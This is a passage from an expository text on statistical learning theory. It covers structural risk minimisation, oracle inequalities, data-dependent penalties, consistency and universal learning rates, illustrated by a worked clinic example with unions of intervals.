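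Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* compares SRM with the best possible learning rule, using an upper bound by Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger and a lower bound from the book by Devroye and colleagues. Suppose the lowest risk in H_k exceeds the lowest risk in the superclass by at most β_k, where β_k tends to zero. Over all distributions with this property, the worst expected excess risk of SRM is at most a constant times the infimum over k of β_k + √(V_k log n / n). For every learning rule, even one designed with knowledge of the β_k, the worst case is at least a constant times the infimum over k of β_k + √(V_k / n). The result assumes that the VC dimensions increase strictly, by no more than a fixed factor at each step, and that the lowest risk in the superclass has a fixed value between 0 and 1/2. SRM is therefore within a factor of about √(log n) of the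 best possible worst case, although the user never supplies the β_k.

### The interval classes with numbers

For the classes H_j of unions of at most j intervals, the VC dimension is 2j. Devroye and colleagues use the penalty √(32 V_j log(en) / n), which for intervals is

√(64 j log(en) / n).

The penalty has no explicit weights because the factor e inside the logarithm already supplies them. In the proof, this factor gives class j a failure probability proportional to e^(−V_j), and these probabilities have a finite sum as long as the VC dimensions keep increasing. The table gives the penalty for two sample sizes.

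| Intervals j | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.097 |
| 16 | 1.023 | 0.123 |

In the clinic's problem, the best rule with one interval has a true risk of 0.18 and the best with two has 0.10, which is also the Bayes risk. Suppose the empirical risks of the fitted rules are close to these values. With 10,000 patients, the penalised risk is 0.18 + 0.256 = 0.436 for one interval and 0.10 + 0.362 = 0.462 for two. SRM therefore returns a single interval, and the clinic's risk is 0.08 above the Bayes risk. SRM would not choose three intervals even if they fitted every patient perfectly, because their penalty alone is 0.443, which exceeds 0.436. It chooses two intervals only from about 18,600 patients onwards.

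The computable bound is also weak at this size. With this penalty, the probability that the true risk of SRM's choice exceeds its penalised risk by more than ε is at most 1.25 exp(−nε²/32). For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, this adds 0.10 to the penalised risk, so the clinic can only certify a true risk of at most 0.54, which is higher than the 0.5 risk of tossing a coin. With a million patients, it can certify about 0.10 + 0.044 + 0.010 = 0.154 for a rule whose true risk is close to 0.10.

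Much of this weakness comes from the constants. With 10,000 patients, the code of the previous section, which allows 128 positions for each endpoint, gives penalties of 0.027 for one interval and 0.035 for two. SRM with these penalties chooses two intervals and certifies a true risk of about 0.14. Both versions of SRM satisfy an oracle inequality, but only this one chooses the right number of intervals at this sample size.

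Sutherland points out that bounds which hold for all distributions tend to be loose, and that minimising a loose bound biases the choice too strongly towards simple classes. The quality of the learned predictor then depends on the user's skill at proving bounds. If some predictor in the superclass makes no errors, an excess risk of order 1/n is possible in a known class, up to logarithmic factors, but SRM with a penalty of order 1/√n does not adapt to this. The user must also choose δ before running the algorithm, unless the range of the loss is the same in every class. In that case, the user can split the square root into a part that depends on the class and a part that depends only on δ, and drop the second part from the penalty because it is the same for every predictor.

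In practice, people usually tune the constant. Sutherland shows how this connects SRM with regularisation, which adds a multiple of the size of the model's weights to its training loss. Take linear predictors with weight vector w, and let H_k contain those with ‖w‖ ≤ r·2^(k−1), where r is fixed in advance. Ignoring slowly varying terms, SRM then minimises the training loss plus λ‖w‖/√n for some constant λ. This is close to standard regularised logistic regression, which penalises ‖w‖² instead, and both penalties give the same set of solutions as λ varies. The particular guarantee derived above doesn't cover a λ tuned on held-out data, because its proof fixes the penalty in advance.

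### Why nobody can evaluate the oracle inequality

The earlier example, in which labels switch at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, shows what the adviser would have to know. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 1/2 and no noise. The best j intervals cover the j longest stretches of 1s, leaving an approximation error of (2/3)·4^(−j). The table below adds twice the penalty for a million patients to this error, omitting the small allowance for δ.

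| Intervals j | Approximation error | Twice the penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.062 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.126 |

The lowest sum is at three intervals, so the excess risk is at most about 0.12. With a hundred million patients, the best class is the fifth, with a sum of about 0.016. We can calculate these sums only because we specified the distribution. The clinic would know the third column of the table but not the second.

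The sample contains some information about the missing column. By the inequality behind SRM, the lowest true risk in H_k lies within p_k of the lowest empirical risk in H_k, so the clinic can estimate how well each small class could do. But with the penalties above and 10,000 patients, p_k exceeds 1 for classes with sixteen or more intervals, so the estimate rules out no value of the true risk. The excess risk is measured against the best of all classes, and the clinic has no useful estimate for most of them.

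Ratsaby (2003), in *A Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Structural Risk Minimisation*, uses SRM's choice of class to estimate the best class. The learner in Ratsaby's problem decides how many examples to draw from each of several categories. The best allocation depends on k*, the complexity of the Bayes classifier, meaning the index of the smallest class that contains it. Because k* depends on the unknown distribution, the algorithm uses the complexity of SRM's current choice instead. This is justified in the limit if the Bayes risk is zero and some class contains a perfect classifier, because the chosen complexity then converges to a value of k*. Ratsaby left open whether the chosen complexity settles at any finite value when the Bayes risk is positive. Convergence also wouldn't show how close the chosen complexity is to k* at a given sample size. In the clinic's problem k* is 2,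 but SRM with the penalty of Devroye and colleagues chooses 1 for 10,000 patients.

### When some class contains the Bayes classifier

The approximation error drops out if a Bayes classifier, one whose true risk equals the Bayes risk, belongs to one of the classes. Theorem 18.3 of the book by Devroye and colleagues covers this case. Let k be the smallest index for which H_k contains a Bayes classifier. Then for every n and ε with

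V_k log(en) ≤ nε²/512,

SRM satisfies

P(L(ĥ) − L* > ε) ≤ Δ exp(−nε²/128) + 8 n^(V_k) exp(−nε²/512).

Here the constant Δ depends only on the VC dimensions and equals 1.25 for the interval classes. The condition on n requires the penalty for H_k to be at most ε/4. The first term on the right covers the event that the true risk of ĥ exceeds its penalised risk, and the second covers the event that the best predictor in H_k has an empirical risk well above its true risk.

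The assumption restricts only the shape of the Bayes classifier. The inputs may follow any distribution, the labels may have any amount of noise, and the superclass may have infinite VC dimension. The clinic's problem satisfies the assumption with k = 2, but the example with label switches at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does not.

Suppose the clinic wants to come within 0.05 of the Bayes risk. With V_2 = 4, the condition on n requires about 14.3 million patients, and the failure probability drops to 0.05 at about 14.6 million. If the clinic knew that two intervals were enough and allowed endpoints only at multiples of 0.01, the previous section's union bound would require only about 15,000. Devroye and colleagues note that refined versions of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality improve the constants. Replacing the logarithm with larger constants also improves the rate from √(log n / n) to 1/√n.

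To use the theorem for choosing a sample size, the clinic would need to know three things:

- that the future patients will come from the same distribution as the sample;
- that some finite number of intervals describes a Bayes classifier exactly, which no sample can confirm;
- the number k itself, or at least an upper limit K on it.

Someone who knows k does not need SRM, because ERM in H_k gives a slightly better guarantee. Someone who knows only K could run ERM in H_K, but the excess risk might then be of order √(V_K / n) even if a single interval would have sufficed. SRM's excess risk is of order √(V_k log n / n), whatever the right k is. Devroye and colleagues consider this SRM's real advantage over the simpler method of running ERM in a class whose index grows with n on a fixed schedule. Both methods are consistent, but the error of the fixed schedule depends on the size of the class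 it has reached. For some noisy distributions, that error is larger than necessary by a factor that grows with n, even though an early class contains the Bayes classifier.

Applying SRM also requires the VC dimensions, or upper bounds on them. These are easy to find for intervals, but for many other classes only loose upper bounds exist. Devroye and colleagues describe a method by Kevin Buescher and P. R. Kumar, called simple empirical covering, that doesn't need them. It uses a small first part of the sample to reduce the superclass to a finite list, keeping the simplest predictor for each way of labelling those points. It then picks the predictor on the list with the lowest error on the rest of the data. Their theorem about the method concerns the limit of unlimited data.

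### Which superclasses allow such a guarantee

The oracle inequality guarantees nonuniform learnability. A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, and both directions of this equivalence have short proofs.

One direction follows from the oracle inequality. For any h in H_k, if n is large enough that 2p_k ≤ ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SRM returns a predictor whose true risk is at most L(h) + ε.

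For the other direction, Sutherland starts from any rule that learns a class H nonuniformly. Let N(h) be the sample size at which the rule's risk is within 1/8 of h's risk with probability at least 6/7, under every distribution. Let H_k contain the predictors with N(h) ≤ k. Every N(h) is finite, so the classes H_1, H_2, ... together make up H, and it remains to show that each has finite VC dimension. If H_k had infinite VC dimension, it would shatter some set of 3k points. By the argument of Blumer and colleagues from the previous section, some member of H_k would then label these points so that, after k examples, the rule has an average error of at least 1/3 on them. Since the error never exceeds 1, it must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 5/21. But that member of H_k has zero risk here, so the rule's error should exceed 1/8 with probability at most 1/7. This contradiction shows that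 H_k has finite VC dimension.

The characterisation shows the limit of what SRM can compete with. Devroye and colleagues show that the class of all predictors on the line is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The same is true of the class of all predictors on the positive integers.

Does one need a penalty at all? For a superclass that has finite VC dimension as a whole, ERM is enough. For every other class, Sterkenburg proves that ERM fails to learn nonuniformly. The proof fixes any competitor h in the class and any large sample size n, and constructs a distribution on which ERM overfits:

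1. The class has infinite VC dimension, so it shatters some set of 2n points. Let each of these be equally likely. The label agrees with h with probability 2/3 and disagrees with probability 1/3, so the true risk of h is 1/3.
2. In a sample of size n, the expected share of examples whose point occurs only once is about 0.61. The share is at least one half with probability greater than 1/5.
3. Among these single examples, one third are expected to have the wrong label, meaning the one that h does not predict. At least a quarter have it with probability at least 1/9.
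4. Both happen together with probability greater than 1/45. The sample then contains at least n/8 points that occur once and have the wrong label.
5. Since the class shatters the whole set, ERM can fit every one of these labels without giving up anything elsewhere, and it must do so to reach the lowest empirical risk. It therefore disagrees with h on at least n/8 of the 2n points, a share of 1/16. At each of them its error probability is 2/3 instead of 1/3.

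The true risk of ERM's choice thus exceeds that of h by at least 1/16 × 1/3 = 1/48, with probability greater than 1/45. These bounds stay the same as n grows, whereas nonuniform learnability requires that, for every ε and δ, the excess eventually fall below ε with failure probability below δ. The bounds are also loose. For large n the two shares settle near 0.61 and 1/3, so the excess is almost always at least 0.03.

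The distribution in the proof changes with n. If the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows, ERM may still succeed, and it is consistent for some classes of infinite VC dimension. The theorem rules out only a sample size that works for all distributions. It also does not show what should replace ERM. Sterkenburg acknowledges that no known result shows that every rule with SRM's guarantees must trade fit against simplicity, and names cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, as a possible exception.

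### Penalties computed from the sample

The penalties so far are the same for every distribution, so they must be large enough for the worst one. Koltchinskii gives three reasons they can be larger than necessary. A bound that holds uniformly over distributions need not be tight for any particular one, its constants are not the best possible, and when the VC dimension is unknown, the user must substitute an upper bound. The ideal penalty for H_k would be the expected value of the largest gap between empirical and true risk in the class. This depends on the unknown distribution but can be estimated from the sample.

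Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, show that any good estimate will do. Let ĥ_k be the predictor that ERM finds in H_k, and suppose one has an estimate R_k of its true risk that is rarely much too low. Precisely, for some constants c and m,

P(L(ĥ_k) > R_k + ε) ≤ c exp(−2mε²) for every ε.

Choosing the class that minimises R_k + √(ln k / m) is equivalent to SRM with the penalty C_k = R_k − L_S(ĥ_k) + √(ln k / m). This penalty is the estimated amount of overfitting plus a small term that grows with the class's position k in the list. The resulting oracle inequality replaces the VC term with the expected value of C_k and adds √(ln(ce) / 2m), so a better estimate R_k gives a better guarantee.

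The paper then covers several estimates. One is the error on m held-out examples. Another counts the ways H_k can label the n points in the sample, whereas the VC dimension refers to the worst possible points. Suppose the clinic's device reports only five distinct values of x. Three intervals are then enough to produce all 32 possible labellings, so further intervals add nothing. For ten intervals and 10,000 patients, the penalty based on this count is about 0.20, of which 0.14 is added because the class is tenth in the list, compared with a distribution-free penalty of 0.81.

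A third estimate is the maximal discrepancy, the largest amount by which the empirical risk of any predictor in H_k on the first half of the sample exceeds its empirical risk on the second half. A large discrepancy means that empirical risks in this class are unreliable guides to true risks. Flipping all the labels in the first half and running ERM on the altered sample gives the discrepancy, so the same program can find both the predictor and its penalty.

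The Rademacher penalty splits the sample at random instead of into halves. Each example receives a sign, +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the penalty depends on the strongest correlation between these signs and the errors of any predictor in the class. Koltchinskii shows that it can be computed by running ERM on randomly relabelled data. A class that fits random labels well is too rich for the sample. Koltchinskii's oracle inequality for this penalty has five times the ideal penalty in place of the VC term, plus terms of order 1/√n. If the structure consists of classes of finite VC dimension, SRM with Rademacher penalties also avoids the extra factor of √(log n), and its risk is optimal up to a constant.

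Bartlett and colleagues use a version of the penalty that averages over the random signs. For single intervals, it is about 2.5/√n whenever no two patients have the same x. With 10,000 patients this is 0.025, a tenth of the distribution-free penalty in the table above. For two intervals it is at most 0.05, and the term for being second in the list adds another 0.025. The clinic's penalised risks are then 0.18 + 0.025 = 0.205 for one interval and at most 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175 for two, so SRM correctly selects two. The oracle inequality of Bartlett and colleagues also limits the expected excess risk to about 0.10 at this sample size, whereas Theorem 18.3 requires about 3.3 million patients for an accuracy of 0.10.

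Data-dependent penalties can be large. For linear classifiers, Bartlett and colleagues derive one from the margin, the distance the classifier keeps between its boundary and the correctly classified points. This penalty is easy to compute and does not grow with the number of input variables, but its constants are so large that it stays above 1 until there are about 170,000 examples, even when the margin is as wide as the data allow. They warn that it may be much worse than their other estimates. The Rademacher penalty and the maximal discrepancy require ERM on relabelled data. For many classes only approximate algorithms exist for this, and Koltchinskii points out that their accuracy is often unknown. His partial remedy is an iterative form of SRM that computes the penalty only over the predictors the search has visited.

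All of these penalties improve the estimate of the estimation error, but they leave the approximation error, which depends on the unknown distribution, unchanged in the inequality. Suppose the line consists of a billion equal strips, each with a fixed label chosen in advance by a coin toss. Ten thousand patients will usually all fall in different strips, so the sample will look just as it would if each patient's label were a fresh coin toss. SRM will return much the same kind of predictor in both cases, with the same penalties and a true risk of about one half. Its excess risk is zero with fresh tosses, because no predictor can do better, but about one half with fixed labels, because the Bayes risk is then zero. The Bayes classifier for the fixed labels is a finite union of intervals, so Theorem 18.3 applies to it, with k around 250 million.

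## What can be proved in the limit of unlimited data

If the clinic in the billion-strip example keeps recruiting patients, every strip eventually contains many of them, the penalty for 250 million intervals becomes small, and SRM finds the right labels. Devroye and colleagues prove that, for every distribution, SRM's true risk tends to the Bayes risk, which is the most ambitious of the three targets. The result is Theorem 18.2 of their book and goes back to Lugosi and Zeger's 1996 paper, but it doesn't give the sample size needed to get close to the Bayes risk.

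### The consistency theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions about the structure:

- for every distribution, the lowest true risk in H_k tends to L* as k grows;
- the VC dimensions V_k are finite, and so is the sum of e^(−V_k) over all classes.

SRM with the penalty p_k = √(32 V_k log(en) / n) is then strongly universally consistent, meaning that for every distribution, L(ĥ) tends to L* with probability one as the clinic adds patients to its sample. Ordinary universal consistency requires only that the expected risk E[L(ĥ)] tend to L*.

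No single class of finite VC dimension can meet the first condition, because for some distributions the risk of its best member is almost 1/2 above L*. Finite unions of intervals meet it when the clinic records only x, but not in the earlier example where the label depends on a second measurement. With several measurements, polynomial classifiers of growing degree would meet it.

The second condition holds if the VC dimensions increase, but it fails if infinitely many classes share the same VC dimension, because the sum then contains the same term infinitely often. In that case the user can replace each V_k in the penalty with a larger number α_k, chosen so that the sum of e^(−α_k) is finite.

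For the proof, let M be the lowest penalised risk, which is the quantity SRM minimises, and write

L(ĥ) − L* = [L(ĥ) − M] + [M − L*].

The difference L(ĥ) − M can exceed ε only if, in some class H_k, the best-fitting predictor has a true risk more than ε + p_k above its empirical risk. By the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality, the probability of this for a given k is at most

8 n^(V_k) exp(−n(ε + p_k)²/32) ≤ 8 n^(V_k) exp(−np_k²/32) exp(−nε²/32).

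The penalty has the right size to make exp(−np_k²/32) equal to (en)^(−V_k). This cancels the factor n^(V_k) and leaves e^(−V_k). Adding up over all classes gives

P(L(ĥ) − M > ε) ≤ Δ exp(−nε²/32), where Δ = 8 Σ e^(−V_k),

and the second condition makes Δ finite. These probabilities also have a finite sum over all sample sizes n. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum occur only finitely often, with probability one. From some sample size on, L(ĥ) − M therefore stays below ε.

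To bound M − L*, we pick a class H_k whose lowest true risk is within ε of L*, which exists by the first condition. Because k is fixed, p_k tends to zero as n grows. Once p_k is below ε/2, M can exceed the lowest true risk in H_k by more than ε only if empirical and true risk differ by more than ε/2 for some predictor in H_k. The probability of this is at most 8 n^(V_k) exp(−nε²/128), which again has a finite sum over n. So M − L* eventually stays below 2ε, and the whole excess risk below 3ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the excess risk tends to zero.

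The class H_k in the last step depends on the distribution, and so does the sample size needed to bring p_k below ε/2. For the strips, the class that contains the Bayes classifier has k around 250 million. With ε = 0.05, bringing its penalty below ε/2 takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ patients.

### Consistent rules without a penalty

ERM can also be strongly universally consistent when the class is chosen by a fixed schedule. By Theorem 18.1 of the same book, this holds for ERM in the class H_k(n) if the classes meet the first condition and have finite VC dimensions, and k(n) grows without limit but slowly enough that V_k(n) log n / n tends to zero. For example, the clinic could allow √n intervals, which is 100 for 10,000 patients and 1,000 for a million. The approximation error vanishes because the classes grow, and they grow slowly enough that the estimation error vanishes too. The class depends only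 on the sample size, so this rule never trades fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg cites this theorem for the consistency of SRM, but it concerns the fixed schedule. SRM's advantage over the schedule remains its oracle inequality.

Buescher and Kumar's simple empirical covering, from the previous section, is also strongly universally consistent. It requires nested classes that meet the first condition and have finite VC dimensions. The first part of the sample, which produces the list of candidates, must grow faster than log n but more slowly than n. Devroye and colleagues report that the known bound on its error at a given sample size is much larger than SRM's, however one splits the sample.

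Unlike these methods, the k-nearest-neighbour rule does not start from a sequence of classes. It also has no penalty and no ordering of predictors by complexity. It predicts a patient's label by a majority vote among the k recorded patients with the closest x, where k is now a number of patients and not the index of a class. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the rule is universally consistent if k grows without limit but more slowly than n. This was the first proof of universal consistency for any rule.

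The nearest-neighbour rule can also do better than SRM at a realistic sample size. If the clinic has 10,000 patients and uses k = 101, each vote comes from a stretch of the line about 0.01 long, so the rule goes wrong only very close to the four boundaries of the two disease regions. Its true risk is about 0.102, whereas SRM with the penalty above picks a single interval and has a risk of at least 0.18. The advantage depends on the distribution. On the billion strips, the nearest recorded patients almost always lie in other strips, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

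A rule can be consistent without generalising at all. An example is the Memorize rule in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*. It stores the sample and predicts, for each new x, the majority label among the stored examples with exactly that x, or a fixed default if there are none. On a countable domain, such as the whole numbers, Memorize is universally consistent, because for any ε > 0 some finite set of points carries all but ε of the probability. Each point in that set with positive probability keeps appearing as the sample grows, so the majority among its stored labels settles on the more probable label.

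Suppose the clinic's device reports x to six decimal places, which allows about a million values. 10,000 patients cover about 1% of the values, and Memorize outputs 0 nearly everywhere else, so its true risk is still about 0.34. With a hundred million patients, it has about a hundred labels for each value, and its risk is very close to the Bayes risk of 0.10. If the device reported x with unlimited precision, no value would ever recur, and the risk would stay at about 0.34 however many patients there were. Memorize is a form of ERM in the class of all predictors, so whether this extreme kind of overfitting is consistent depends on the domain.

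### What consistency is worth

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude from Memorize that consistency is a very weak requirement. They add that, under the distributions that occur in practice, a consistent rule may need so many examples that nobody ever benefits from the guarantee. When a rule performs badly, a PAC guarantee lets the user bound the estimation error and infer whether the class is at fault, whereas the user can't tell from consistency alone whether the estimation error or the approximation error is too large.

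They also point out that it is easy to make other rules consistent. On a countable domain, one can run any nonuniform learner, such as SRM with a structure that contains only simple predictors, and compute its upper bound on the true risk of the result. The combined rule keeps the result if the bound is below a threshold and otherwise switches to Memorize. For this rule to be consistent, the threshold has to tend to zero as the sample grows. If the labels are noisy, the bound eventually stays above the threshold, so the convergence is due to Memorize alone.

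Sterkenburg, following a 2007 book by Peter Grünwald, mentions the reply that consistency could serve as a sanity check, which a justified rule must pass but which is not enough to justify it. This is compatible with the view of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who object to preferring one rule over another merely because it is consistent. The check excludes some bad rules, such as ERM over all finite unions of intervals, which may keep choosing tiny intervals forever when x is real-valued. But it also excludes ERM in H_2, which would be a better choice than SRM if the clinic knew that two intervals suffice. The check is therefore reasonable only for a user unwilling to assume anything about the distribution.

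### Speeds that hold for every distribution

A consistency guarantee would be stronger if it also gave a rate of convergence. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study how fast a learning rule's expected risk falls as the sample grows and the distribution stays fixed. They argue that this setting matches practice better than PAC theory does, because a practitioner has one data source and can collect more from it.

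They first assume that the class contains predictors with true risk arbitrarily close to zero. A class is learnable at the rate R(n) if some learning rule achieves, for every such distribution,

E[L(ĥ)] ≤ C · R(cn) for all n,

where the positive constants C and c may depend on the distribution. In PAC learning they may not.

The constants in an exponential rate can differ greatly between distributions. Suppose there are infinitely many towns, where town k has k houses, and a disease strikes some set of houses in a single town. Each predictor in the class assigns 1 to some houses of one town and 0 to every other house. The class can fit any labelling of the houses in any town, so it has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. Now suppose that all patients come from one town with 20,000 houses, that each record comes from a random house, and that a fair coin toss for each house has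 already decided whether it is affected. After n records, a learner can only guess the labels of the unseen houses, so its expected error is about ½ · e^(−n/20,000). That is 0.30 after 10,000 records and about 0.00002 after 200,000. In a town of 20 million houses, the error after 200,000 records would still be 0.495. The error decreases exponentially in both towns, but c is 1/20,000 in the first and 1/20,000,000 in the second.

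Bousquet and colleagues prove that with at least three predictors in the class only three optimal speeds are possible:

- exponential, or e^(−n);
- linear, or 1/n;
- arbitrarily slow, which means that for any learning rule and any sequence that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the expected risk is of at least that order at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Trees as games

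Two kinds of infinite tree determine which speed a class has. Each describes a game between an adversary and a learner. In the first, the adversary names a point in each round, and the learner chooses a label for it. The learner wins as soon as no predictor in the class fits all the labels chosen so far. If the adversary can keep the game going forever, whatever the learner chooses, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. Each node of the tree holds the next point for the adversary to name, and the two branches below it correspond to the two labels. The tree is named after Nick Littlestone, who studied finite trees of this kind in the 1980s.

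A threshold rule predicts 1 whenever x is at least some number t. If x is a real number, the adversary can make the game last forever by starting with 1/2, continuing with 1/4 if the learner chooses the label 1 and with 3/4 otherwise, and halving the remaining range in every later round. If x and t are whole numbers, the learner can win by choosing 1 for the first point. If that point is 10, for example, then t is at most 10, so only finitely many thresholds remain, and the learner can rule out at least one of them in every further round. The game then always ends, but it may last any number of rounds because the first point can be arbitrarily large. In the class of towns and houses, the learner also wins by choosing 1 first, because this leaves only the finitely many sets of houses in one town.

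In the other game the adversary names one point in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the learner labels them all. A plan that lets the adversary continue forever is an infinite VC–Littlestone tree, or VCL tree. A class of VC dimension d has no such tree, because it shatters no set of d + 1 points. The class of finite unions of intervals has one, because any labelling of finitely many distinct points matches some finite union.

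If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal speed is exponential. If it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the optimal speed is linear, and if it has an infinite VCL tree, learning is arbitrarily slow. Thresholds on the whole numbers can therefore be learned exponentially fast, whereas on the real line the best speed is 1/n. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so PAC theory does not distinguish between them. Fixing the distribution does not always improve the rate, though. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which no rule improves on the PAC rate d/n by more than a constant factor.

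ERM often misses the optimal speed. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found that under the same assumption ERM has four possible speeds on the classes it can learn: e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. Suppose, for example, that the class is thresholds on whole numbers and every label is 0. ERM must return a threshold, and may place it just above the largest x in the sample. It then errs whenever a new patient has a larger x, which happens with probability up to about 1/n. A better learner predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a label 1, so it never errs here.

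### Speeds with noisy labels

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption of a nearly perfect predictor and measure the excess over the lowest true risk in the class. They find four optimal speeds: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(n^(−1/2)) and arbitrarily slow. The speed e^(−o(n)) means that a rule can come as close to exponential speed as one likes, for instance e^(−n/log n), but can't reach it for every distribution. The speed o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but no faster rate fixed in advance holds for all of them.

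A finite class has the speed e^(−n). For infinite classes, the speed depends on the same trees. It is e^(−o(n)) if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, o(n^(−1/2)) if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite VCL tree. Their learning rule, whose guarantees are stronger than consistency, includes a universally consistent rule to handle distributions whose Bayes risk is below the lowest risk in the class. On these distributions, a consistent rule eventually has lower risk than every member of the class.

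*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* gives three speeds for ERM without the assumption: e^(−n) if the class is finite, o(n^(−1/2)) if it is infinite with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse if the VC dimension is infinite. These results, like those of Hanneke and Xu for perfect labels, are for the worst choice among predictors that fit equally well. The table compares the best rule with ERM on six classes.

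| Class | Best rule, near-perfect predictor in class | Best rule, any distribution | ERM, near-perfect predictor in class | ERM, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval, endpoints at multiples of 0.01 | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Label 1 at exactly one whole number | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
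| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Sets of houses in one town | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |
| Finite unions of intervals | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | may not converge | may not converge |

Even if the clinic knows that it has the fastest speed, it cannot work out from that when to stop collecting data. Hanneke and Moran's proof for finite classes uses the gap γ between the lowest true risk in the class and the next lowest. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, ERM fails to pick a best predictor with probability at most 2N exp(−γ²n/2), where N is the number of predictors. For single intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.01, N is 5,051. In the clinic's problem, moving one endpoint of the best interval by 0.01 raises the risk by 0.008, so γ = 0.008 and the bound drops below 0.05 at about 380,000 patients.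 If the disease instead has probability 0.51 in the two regions and 0.49 elsewhere, rather than 0.9 and 0.1, then γ is 0.0002 and the bound drops below 0.05 at about 610 million patients. The class and the speed are the same in both cases, and the clinic does not know γ.

If the clinic knows that the Bayes risk is zero, it can test its predictor on fresh patients and stop once the error is low. This doesn't work with noisy labels, because an error of 0.3 may be the best possible, or the rule may find a much better predictor with more data.

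### The speed of SRM

No published work appears to classify the universal rates of SRM, although some of the results above apply to it. On finite unions of intervals, every learning rule can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution, so no choice of penalty could add a convergence rate to Theorem 18.2. The slow cases are distributions that finite unions approximate only gradually. If some class H_k contains a Bayes classifier, the bound from the previous section gives SRM a rate of √(log n / n), with a constant that depends on V_k.

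SRM converges faster if, in addition, the Bayes risk is zero. Its expected risk is then of order log n / n, a result that Devroye and colleagues give as an exercise, again from Lugosi and Zeger. The penalties may be of almost any size, as long as they increase with k and each tends to zero as n grows. This works because some predictor in H_k fits the sample perfectly, so SRM never chooses a class with a higher penalty. Once the penalty for H_k is small enough, SRM also stops choosing smaller classes whose best predictor makes errors. From then on it behaves like ERM in a class that contains a perfect predictor. In the clinic's problem with noise-free labels, SRM moves from one interval to two at about 11,350 patients. Before that, its true risk is at least 0.1, which is why its guarantee at a given sample size does not reflect the faster rate.

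Whether SRM attains a rate of o(n^(−1/2)) with noisy labels seems to be open. If SRM eventually settled on one class H_k that contains a Bayes classifier, it would converge as fast as ERM does in that class. However, Ratsaby left open whether the chosen complexity settles when the Bayes risk is positive. The closest later work, *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, examines whether one rule can have good universal and uniform rates at once, but for a given list of predictors scored by squared error.

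SRM's guarantee also does not extend to some quickly learnable classes. In an example by Bousquet and colleagues, each x is a finite list of real numbers, and its label is 1 exactly when the list contains a fixed unknown number y. The first positive example reduces the candidates for y to the finitely many numbers on its list, and the class is learnable exponentially fast. But y has uncountably many possible values, so any division into countably many classes puts infinitely many of them into at least one class, which then has infinite VC dimension. Therefore no structure made of classes with finite VC dimension can include all these predictors.

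## Impossibility theorems for finite samples

SRM failed on the billion strips with 10,000 patients, but its penalty was not at fault. Three theorems in the book by Devroye and colleagues limit what any learning rule or any estimate of the Bayes risk can achieve. All three proofs assign the labels by coin tosses and average over the tosses. Some outcome of the tosses must then be at least as bad as the average.

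### Random labels on many points

By Theorem 7.1, for every learning rule, every sample size n and every ε > 0, there is a distribution, which may depend on n, with Bayes risk 0 on which the rule's expected risk is at least 1/2 − ε. The proof has four steps.

1. Let x take K values, all equally likely. Toss a fair coin once for each value, and give the result as a label to every patient with that value. Someone who knew all the tosses would never err, so L* = 0 whatever the coins show.
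2. The rule sees n patients. The next patient's value differs from all of theirs with probability (1 − 1/K)^n.
3. In that case the sample holds no information about the label, because the coin for the new value is independent of everything the rule has seen. The prediction is wrong with probability 1/2.
4. Averaged over the tosses, the expected risk is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/K)^n. At least one labelling must give the rule a risk as high as this average, and a large K brings the average as close to 1/2 as one likes.

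With 1,000 patients and a million values, the bound is 0.4995. Devroye and colleagues remark that even 100 million examples cannot guarantee a risk within 1/4 of the Bayes risk. By the formula, 145 million values are enough to show this.

Bad labellings are also common. If we draw a labelling of the million values and a sample of 1,000 patients at random, then by Hoeffding's inequality the rule's risk is below 0.49 with probability less than 10⁻⁷⁸. But no labelling is bad for every rule, since a rule that ignores the data and always returns that labelling has zero risk when it is the true one.

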